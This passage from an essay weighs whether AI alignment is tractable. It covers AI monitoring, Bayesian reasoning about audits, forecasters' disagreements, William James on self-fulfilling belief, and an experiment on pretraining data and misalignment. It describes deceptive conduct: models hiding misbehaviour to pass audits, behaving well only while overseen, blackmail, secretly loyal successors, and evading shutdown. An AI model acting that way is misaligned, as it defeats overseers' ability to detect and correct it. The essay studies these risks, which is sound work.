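Other organisations see the same trend. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A government institute and two competing companies have found the same trend in different models, which is better evidence than three tests of one model would have been.

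A model that is hard to monitor may still be well behaved, so this trend doesn't show that training is failing. But it makes timely success less likely, because developers lose a chance to catch their mistakes. It also lowers the value of future good results, since testers will see less of how a model produced them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "Alignment is not solved" and concludes that this makes oversight more important. Lindsey's team hopes to compensate by inspecting what happens inside a model, but AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace readable reasoning yet.

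Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points to a more basic difficulty, the lack of settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks much of the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature.

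### From weak systems to strong ones

Even a perfect test of today's models would be incomplete evidence, because the worry is about later ones. Yudkowsky has long argued that people must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try. In their 2025 book, he and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it after launch, and conditions in space never exactly match those in the laboratory. Developers can likewise test an AI system while it is too weak to overpower anyone, but they need it to behave well when it is strong enough to do so. If it doesn't, they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

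In *AI safety seems hard to measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky explained why an AI system's good behaviour might not last. A model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, he argued, much as the cyclist Lance Armstrong passed drug tests for years while doping. It may also behave well while people have power over it, as King Lear's daughters flattered him until he handed over his kingdom. Nobody can observe in advance how it will behave once they lose that power. Karnofsky also compared work on today's models to medical research on mice, which may be too simple to have the problem researchers want to cure.

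Trends measured on weaker systems can reverse. Großmann cites a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues trained models to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. More training improved the true quality at first and then made it worse, so extrapolating from the early results would have predicted the wrong direction.

The best reply is that people don't have to leap from today's models to superintelligence, because they can learn from each model in between. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to keep getting these chances because he thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that training a model takes an enormous amount of capital, a model improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth.

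In the same discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one commenter replied that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between successive models keeps growing. Another asked what units this assumed, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They suggested measuring how often a new model would beat its predecessor on the same request, and had the impression that the gap, measured this way, wasn't growing.

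Even a constant gap between successive models adds up. Suppose each model beats its predecessor 60% of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, these odds multiply with each generation, so after ten generations the newest model would beat the original about 98% of the time. If each model helps to check its successor, the job may get no harder, but people don't improve with each release, so they would fall further behind the systems they are supposed to oversee.

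The history of the blackmail problem supports the reply. Within about a year, researchers found the failure in a harmless fictional setting, worked out a cause and developed training that carried over to other situations. This worked because the problem appeared in weak models first and was easy to see. A tendency to deceive that emerges only when a model could get away with it would not show up early in weak models or be easy to see. Gradual learning also takes time, and Cotra writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

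Yudkowsky is therefore right that no result on today's models can guarantee success with stronger ones, but these results may still be some evidence of how hard alignment is.

### What an audit is worth

How strongly a result supports a claim depends on how likely the result would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model passes a safety audit with probability 0.9 if alignment is tractable and 0.6 if it isn't. The numbers are invented, but the second is high because a model can look safe even if nobody knows how to align its successors.

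Bayes' rule tells us how to change a credence when a result comes in:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if alignment is tractable ÷ its probability if alignment is not tractable).

For a pass, the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. A researcher who starts with a credence of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1. One pass raises them to 1.5 to 1, a credence of 0.6. For a failure, the fraction is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, so her credence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, and she would need four independent passes to offset it.

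Ten independent passes would multiply her odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, which gives a credence of 0.98. But audits are seldom independent, because auditors share methods and assumptions. If alignment isn't tractable, there may be a dangerous flaw that none of their methods can detect, perhaps because it appears only in stronger systems.

Let *b* be the probability of such a blind spot if alignment isn't tractable. When there is one, a flawed model passes each audit with probability 0.9, just as a good one would. When there isn't, the model passes less often, at whatever rate keeps the overall chance of passing a single audit at 0.6. One pass then always moves her credence to 0.6, but further passes have very different effects:

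| Probability of a shared blind spot (*b*) | After one pass | After ten passes | Limit, however many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If there is an even chance that the auditors have a blind spot, passing ten audits is only slightly stronger evidence than passing one. Ten passes rule out the flaws that the auditors could have detected but are no evidence against the others. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 can never get above 1/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the chance of a blind spot, so a hundred more audits of the same kind would be a waste of money.

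This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Garriga-Alonso disagree. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive problems will mostly stay hidden until systems are dangerous, which makes *b* very high. In the extreme case, a pass is as likely in his world as in an optimist's, so the fraction is 1 and a pass is no evidence. Garriga-Alonso thinks problems will show up early and often, which makes *b* low. They can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same successful audit, but their claims about how failures appear can be tested.

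Researchers can test this by deliberately building a flaw into a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. If they often do, *b* is lower for flaws of that kind. Using several unrelated methods also helps, because a flaw is less likely to escape all of them.

The point also applies to the argument in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic gives four grounds for doubting that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the new models, and its audit of them. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, but "very unlikely" overall. The stronger overall rating is reasonable if the four grounds would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic's experience with earlier models consists partly of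 earlier audits, so a flaw that its audits can't detect could undermine two of the four grounds at once.

A result is at least weak evidence for a hypothesis if it was more likely on that hypothesis than on the alternative. A researcher can check this by asking what she would have expected to see if she were wrong. Even if alignment were intractable, she would expect a model to improve on a benchmark after training aimed at that benchmark, so the improvement should barely change her confidence. She would be more surprised if three million tokens of ethical advice changed how a model behaves when acting on its own. That finding is modest evidence for tractability. The AISI incident is modest evidence against it, and the decline in monitoring is evidence against timely success in particular.

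The same check applies to pessimists. Hubinger recommends research that could convince the world that the hard problems are real, and a commenter on his essay replied that a good experiment must also be able to show that they aren't. If a researcher would count a model's misbehaviour as proof that alignment is hard, and its good behaviour as proof that it has learned to deceive her, her belief no longer depends on the evidence. If bad behaviour is evidence against tractability, good behaviour must be evidence for it, though perhaps only slight evidence.

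### Forecasters who could not agree

Disagreements of this kind can persist through long, friendly discussion. In a project that began in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposite views of AI risk, and it published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

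The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answers to even the best questions to narrow their disagreement only slightly. The answer to one of the top questions would close about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap on average.

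Part of the reason is mathematical. If the sceptics had expected the evidence, on average, to raise their estimate, they should have raised it already, and the concerned group should likewise have lowered theirs if they had expected it to fall. A question can therefore be expected to bring the two groups together only if they disagree beforehand about the answer. If both assign the same probability to evaluators finding dangerous abilities, neither expects the result to surprise the other group more than itself.

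The average also doesn't show how much a startling result could change a forecast. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic needs evidence about 208 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Four independent failures, each four times as likely if catastrophe is coming, would multiply the odds by 256 and take the sceptic to about 24%. The low starting figure is therefore a smaller obstacle than the groups' possible disagreement over which results count as such failures. A sceptic might see a model's attack on a real company as an ordinary software fault that engineers will fix, while a concerned forecaster might see it as an early sign of a problem that engineers can't fix.

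The study is now old, and it concerned AI risk in general, which depends on alignment but also on how capable AI becomes and how people use it. Participants made their forecasts before the incidents of 2026, so they may have been wrong to expect little evidence in the near term. The two groups disagreed less over a longer timescale. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Those effects could be extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. They still suggest that many of the sceptics doubted the danger would come this century more than they doubted it would come at all.

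## Can believing in success help to bring it about?

James was interested in cases where what people expect helps determine what happens. The timely-success claim might be one, because whether people align very capable systems in time depends partly on how hard they try and how well they cooperate. By contrast, a forecaster's estimate of AI risk has almost no effect on the risk.

### The climber and the passengers

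In two essays, *The Sentiment of Rationality* (1882) and *Is Life Worth Living?* (1895), James imagines a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber has never tried such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can make it. If he feels sure of himself, he jumps well and lives, but if he doubts, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. In the earlier essay, the doubting climber has just been reading Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief*.

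The climber turns out to be right whichever attitude he takes, and James thinks he should take the one that saves him. James expresses the general idea as M + x, where M is the whole world apart from a person's response to it, and x is that response with all its results. When x matters, nobody can work out the outcome from M alone. James also warns that even a small x can matter, just as a feather can tip a heavy object that is barely balanced.

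*The Will to Believe* has a similar example about a group. A few robbers can loot a train of brave passengers because the robbers rely on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists, before anyone comes to help. If each passenger believed that the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. James says that armies, governments and sports teams depend on the same kind of trust.

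James's climber needs only his own belief, but a train passenger who resists the robbers because he wrongly expects the others to join him will be alone and may be killed. A single alignment researcher is more like the passenger, since success depends mostly on what thousands of other people do.

### Does James require belief to have such effects?

Aikin and Talisse think James lets a person follow her passional nature only if the option is genuine, reason can't decide it, and believing helps to bring about the morally better outcome (quoted in Magnus). If they are right, James's permission can't extend to the solvability claim, because no belief can make a feasible method exist.

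Jackman thinks Aikin and Talisse read James too narrowly. On their reading, James permits belief only when the evidence leaves a genuine option open and believing helps to create the fact. Jackman thinks James accepts either condition as sufficient. He points out that James was mainly defending religious faith, and that a right to believe in God only if God's existence depended on our belief would be little comfort to a religious person. James did speculate that God might draw strength from human loyalty, but Jackman notes in *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* that James treated this as a mere possibility.

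The order of James's essay supports Jackman. After the train example, James imagines a listener complaining that such cases have nothing to do with religion, then argues for faith from what a doubter stands to lose. If he permitted only beliefs that help make themselves true, he would have had to show that religious belief does this, which he doesn't try to do.

Magnus also treats the two grounds as separate, and only the second lets the value of survival count as a reason for believing.

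James also permits beliefs that lead to disaster. Jackman observes that a climber who is convinced he will fall has as much right to his belief as the one who leaps successfully, although James might call him asinine for holding it. By the same reasoning, researchers who despair of alignment would have a right to their despair even if it made failure more likely.

### Is a belief evidence for itself?

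Aikin and Talisse agree that the climber may believe he will survive. But they deny that he is an exception to Clifford's rule, because they think he has evidence. If he knows that confidence makes success more likely, and he notices that he is confident, then his confidence is evidence that he will succeed.

Someone watching from another ridge could reason this way, but Magnus argues that the climber can't. While he is deciding, the climber knows that he will survive if he believes and fall if he doesn't, but he doesn't know whether he will believe. He gets that missing evidence only after he has formed the belief it was supposed to justify.

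Magnus also thinks it is unstable to treat one's own credence as evidence. Suppose a weather forecaster studies her charts and becomes 70% confident of rain. She knows that her forecasts are usually accurate. If she counted her confidence as a further reason to expect rain, she would have to raise it, and then she would have a still stronger reason, even though the charts hadn't changed.

Jackman adds that James's climber is simply confident and never thinks about the effects of his confidence. Even if he did, he would have the sufficient evidence Clifford asks for only if his confidence made success very likely, and James never describes belief as being that powerful. Suppose confidence among alignment researchers could double the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. That would be encouraging, but a 0.6 chance would still fall far short of Clifford's standard.

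### From credence to chance

Magnus gives a numerical version of the climber's case, in which the climber's chance of survival equals his credence that he will survive. If he is certain he will survive, he will, and if he thinks his chances are even, they are. Every credence he could have is accurate, so advising him to fit his beliefs to the facts doesn't help him choose one.

Magnus then adds a 10% chance that something like a gust of wind ruins the jump, so the chance of survival is now 0.9 times the climber's credence that he will survive. If he is certain of surviving, he has a 90% chance and is slightly overconfident. The only exactly accurate credence is 0, so a climber who cared only about accuracy would have to be certain that he was about to die, and his chance of survival would then be 0. Magnus thinks it is better for him to believe he will survive and probably survive.

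This is a good objection to the view that beliefs should match the facts whatever the consequences. But its force depends on how much belief raises the chance of success. The last three rows of the following table apply Magnus's method to alignment, with invented numbers. In the table, *c* stands for one person's credence in the first three rows and for a whole field's shared credence in the last two.

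| Who believes | Chance of success | Accurate credence | Chance if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | *c* | Any | 1 |
| Climber with a risk of gusts | 0.9*c* | 0 | 0.9 |
| One alignment researcher | 0.4 + 0.001*c* | About 0.4004 | 0.401 |
| The whole field, gradual effect | 0.3 + 0.3*c* | About 0.43 | 0.6 |
| The whole field, sudden effect | 0.8 if *c* is above 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.8 | 0.8 |

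The single researcher's credence is accurate when it equals the chance of success that results from her holding it. Solving *c* = 0.4 + 0.001*c* gives 0.4/0.999, or about 0.4004. If she became certain of success, the chance would rise only to 0.401, and she would be badly overconfident.

She might reply that 0.0006 is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. With eight billion people in danger, it would save nearly five million lives on average. But a small harm could easily outweigh an effect this small. If certainty also made her overlook flaws in her method, and this lowered the chance of success by 0.001, the net effect of her belief would be more than three million extra deaths on average. She has no way to measure either effect, so she can't know whether the stakes give her more reason to believe or to doubt.

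A whole field has more influence over the outcome. In the gradual case, the accurate credence satisfies *c* = 0.3 + 0.3*c*, so *c* is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If everyone were certain of success, the chance of success would be 0.6, so collective overconfidence would raise it by about 17 percentage points.

This advantage would be difficult to keep, because it lasts only as long as people don't check their prospects. If people who were certain of success looked honestly, they would lower their credence to 0.6. That would reduce the chance of success to 0.48, so they would lower their credence again and end up back at about 0.43. One person also can't produce the advantage alone, because in a field of a thousand people with equal influence, each person's credence adds at most 0.0003 to the chance of success.

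A "hyperstition" is a belief that helps to make itself true. The forum post *Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality* gives the example of one person who believes he can become a millionaire and does, and another who believes he can become a trillionaire and ends up with a hundred billion dollars. The second person's belief is less accurate, but he is much richer. The post concludes that being optimistic about AI because optimism might have good effects isn't compatible with rationality.

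One commenter replies that the post confuses beliefs that make themselves true with useful false beliefs, and that only the second kind has to conflict with rationality. The would-be millionaire's belief is of the first kind, and the would-be trillionaire's is of the second. Another commenter asks how people who had deliberately adopted a false belief could tell whether it was working. This problem is especially serious for alignment researchers, because much of their job is to find out whether their methods work.

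The sudden case avoids the problem. If the field's shared credence is 0.8, the chance of success is 0.8, and if it is 0.1, the chance is 0.1. Each expectation is accurate once people share it, and they cannot use evidence about the technical problem to decide which to adopt. James's reasoning is strongest here, because people can choose the better outcome without believing anything false.

But only the group has this choice. An individual can find out what her colleagues expect. If nearly all of them put the chance of success at 0.1, then it is 0.1, and her own optimism is a mistake. To get from one state to the other, many people have to change their minds at about the same time, and each needs some reason to think the others will.

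Which of these shapes fits alignment depends on how belief is supposed to affect the outcome.

### Effort and recruitment

James writes in *The Sentiment of Rationality* that success often depends on energy, and energy on faith that we shall not fail. The maths experiment by Tenney, Logg and Moore gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. An extra 21 points of confidence was accompanied by 1 extra point of performance, a slope of about 0.05, and even that point may have been due to chance. People who predicted the results expected a 12-point difference in performance, a slope of nearly 0.6.

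If the same slope held for alignment, the field's chance of success would be 0.3 + 0.05*c*. The accurate credence would be about 0.32, and complete confidence would raise the chance only to 0.35. A short maths test is a poor model of a decade of research, and optimists did search longer in the same researchers' Waldo experiment. But the predictions suggest that people greatly overestimate how much confidence improves performance, and our intuitions about James's climber may be unreliable too.

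Belief could have a larger effect through recruitment. A talented student who thinks alignment is hopeless will probably choose another career, and a foundation that thinks so will probably fund something else. If a few confident people attract others, their optimism could make success more likely even if it doesn't improve their own work.

Great confidence can also keep people away. Garriga-Alonso left alignment work because he thought current strategies would succeed without it. A student choosing a career has most reason to join when she thinks the problem is serious and her work could make a difference. That belief is closer to the contribution claim than to confidence in timely success. Recruitment may therefore be strongest when people are unsure of the outcome. If so, recruiters should explain what useful work remains, which they can do without predicting success.

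### Trust among developers and states

The train passengers' problem has a close parallel in AI development. Suppose each company would like to slow down if its rivals did, but would lose ground if it slowed down alone. If each company expects the others to keep racing, each has a reason to race, and by racing it confirms the others' expectation.

Suppose, for example, that a company gains 10 units if everyone slows down and loses 5 if it slows down alone. Let *q* be its credence that the others will slow down. Slowing down is the better choice if 10*q* > 5(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* is above one third. If every company's credence is 0.4, they will all slow down, and if it is 0.2, none will. In both cases, their expectations alone bring about the outcome. This is the sudden effect in the table. A credence of 0.4 is enough to bring about the better result, so no company has to believe that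 its rivals will cooperate, or even think it more likely than not.

These companies need to trust one another, which is different from being confident about alignment. Confidence about alignment could make cooperation harder, because a company that thinks alignment is nearly solved sees less benefit in extra time. If it expects to gain only 2 units from a joint slowdown, it will slow down only if 2*q* > 5(1 − *q*), so *q* has to be above about 0.71. It might slow down more readily if it were more worried, but it would still need some hope that people would use the extra time well, because a temporary slowdown achieves little if no amount of research could help.

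A commenter on *Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality* suggests using "faith" to mean acting on a shared positive expectation in a way that helps make it true. In the example given, Alice brings a dish to a community meal because she expects everyone else to, and there is plenty of food. She loses little if she is wrong. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff, and a country that does so may fear for its security, so they have more reason to ask for evidence first.

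Companies and governments can also get evidence about what the others will do, because they have months to make an agreement, while James's passengers have no time. They can promise to slow down on condition that others do, and inspect one another's computing centres. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown, and these tools could reduce the need for trust. If inspections raised each company's credence from 0.2 to 0.4, the companies in the example would all slow down, and each would be following its evidence, as Clifford wanted.

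Expectations may already be making success less likely. The forum post *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment* asks whether *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contributed to the race to build advanced AI. The series predicted rapid progress and intense competition between the United States and China. Such a prediction could plausibly encourage a race, but it is hard to know how many readers would have raced anyway.

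The same post quotes Amodei, who calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He is right about people who think nothing they do can make a difference, since they have no reason to try. But pessimism short of that needn't have the same effect. MIRI's leaders responded to their own pessimism by campaigning for a halt. If the campaign won researchers enough time, pessimism would have made success more likely.

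### What AI systems read about AI

Belief might also influence AI systems through what people write. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of that text describes AI systems, including fictional ones that turn against people. If a model learns from it that AIs deceive their makers, it might do the same when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

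*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by comparing four versions of a fairly small language model. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and science fiction passages. The added documents showed AIs behaving badly in the third version's training text and behaving well in high-stakes situations in the fourth's.

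The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and other popular material on AI safety, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no matching documents for them.

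| What the model read | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to questions they didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers, but adding more bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would give misaligned answers half the time, so the 51% on the article questions isn't evidence of a strong preference for misbehaviour.

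The effect of the positive documents lasted after the researchers trained all four versions to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about AIs behaving well. Surprisingly, the version trained on documents about AIs behaving badly now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. The harm did last in other versions, where they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining.

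These were small models answering simple questions. They couldn't carry out long tasks, and the researchers didn't use the reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on. Choosing the good answer from a list is much easier than behaving well while pursuing a difficult goal. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose writing influenced the experiment, says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical".

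Even if the effect holds for much larger models, it gives people little reason to be optimistic. Tice and colleagues varied stories about how AIs behave, not people's opinions about whether alignment will succeed. People can write about honest AIs, or about AIs that deceive their overseers, whether or not they expect alignment to succeed. If anything in the experiment resembles James's climber, it is the model, which predicts what an AI assistant would do and then does it, regardless of the researchers' own confidence.

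The results don't support keeping quiet about the dangers either. Many of the positive documents discuss them openly, describing an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A commenter on the hyperstition post, apparently one of the researchers, says they don't recommend removing negative material about AI from the training data and found it much more effective to add good examples. Developers can also add these examples late in pretraining. When Tice and colleagues put the positive documents only into the last 1% of pretraining, the model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when they had included such documents throughout. A company can do this regardless of what its staff believe or what the public writes. The main drawback was that the models' average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

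### When confidence lowers the chance

Believing in success can also prevent it. Clifford's shipowner would probably have found the faults in his ship if he had been less sure it was seaworthy. Similarly, an AI company that thinks alignment is tractable may build faster, test less, and spend less on ways to stop a system that misbehaves. Governments that share its confidence may see no need for regulation.

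Suppose, for example, that the chance of success is 0.7 − 0.4*c*, where *c* is everyone's credence in success. The chance is then 0.3 if everyone is certain of success and 0.7 if everyone is certain of failure. Either belief would be badly wrong, and the only accurate credence is 0.5. If, as in James's example of the climber, the value of survival can justify a belief that makes survival more likely, it would here justify believing that alignment will fail.

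A more realistic model would include both effects. Let effort rise in proportion to *c* and caution in proportion to 1 − *c*, and suppose that people need both. The chance of success might then be 0.3 + 0.6*c*(1 − *c*). It is 0.3 when people are certain of success or certain of failure, and it peaks at 0.45 when *c* is 0.5. The accurate credence is about 0.448, which gives almost the same chance, so people lose very little by holding it.

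That result depends partly on the starting figure. If we replace 0.3 with 0.1, the accurate credence falls to about 0.19, which is also the chance of success. A credence of 0.5 would raise that chance to 0.25, so a field in serious trouble might gain something from being more hopeful than its evidence allows. But certainty would reduce the chance to 0.1.

A single figure for a whole field also hides how confidence can affect people in different roles. It may help a researcher persist with a difficult experiment, but it may also lead the person who approves new models to release one carelessly. Raising everyone's confidence would have both effects, and the second could be much larger.

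Aikin and Talisse have a related worry, that people who adopt a belief for its effects must avoid doubting it and will come to find doubt morally repugnant. Magnus answers that the climber needs confidence only for the leap. Once he has landed, his belief no longer affects the outcome, and he can think about the matter as freely as anyone else. This is a fair defence of the climber. But alignment researchers would have to stay confident for years while evidence about their methods kept arriving, and they would have a motive to ignore any evidence that threatened their confidence.

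Confidence cannot change whether alignment is solvable, and it could do more harm if alignment is unsolvable, because it would encourage people to build systems that nobody can align.

Suppose that if alignment is solvable, confidence raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.7 by speeding up the search for a method. If it is unsolvable, doubt leads people to stop building AI often enough to give them a 0.3 chance of survival, while confidence leads them to carry on and reduces that chance to zero. Let *s* be the probability that alignment is solvable. On average, confidence helps if 0.2*s* > 0.3(1 − *s*), which means *s* must be above 0.6. People would therefore have to estimate how likely alignment is to be solvable, using only the evidence, before they could tell whether confidence would improve the chance of survival.
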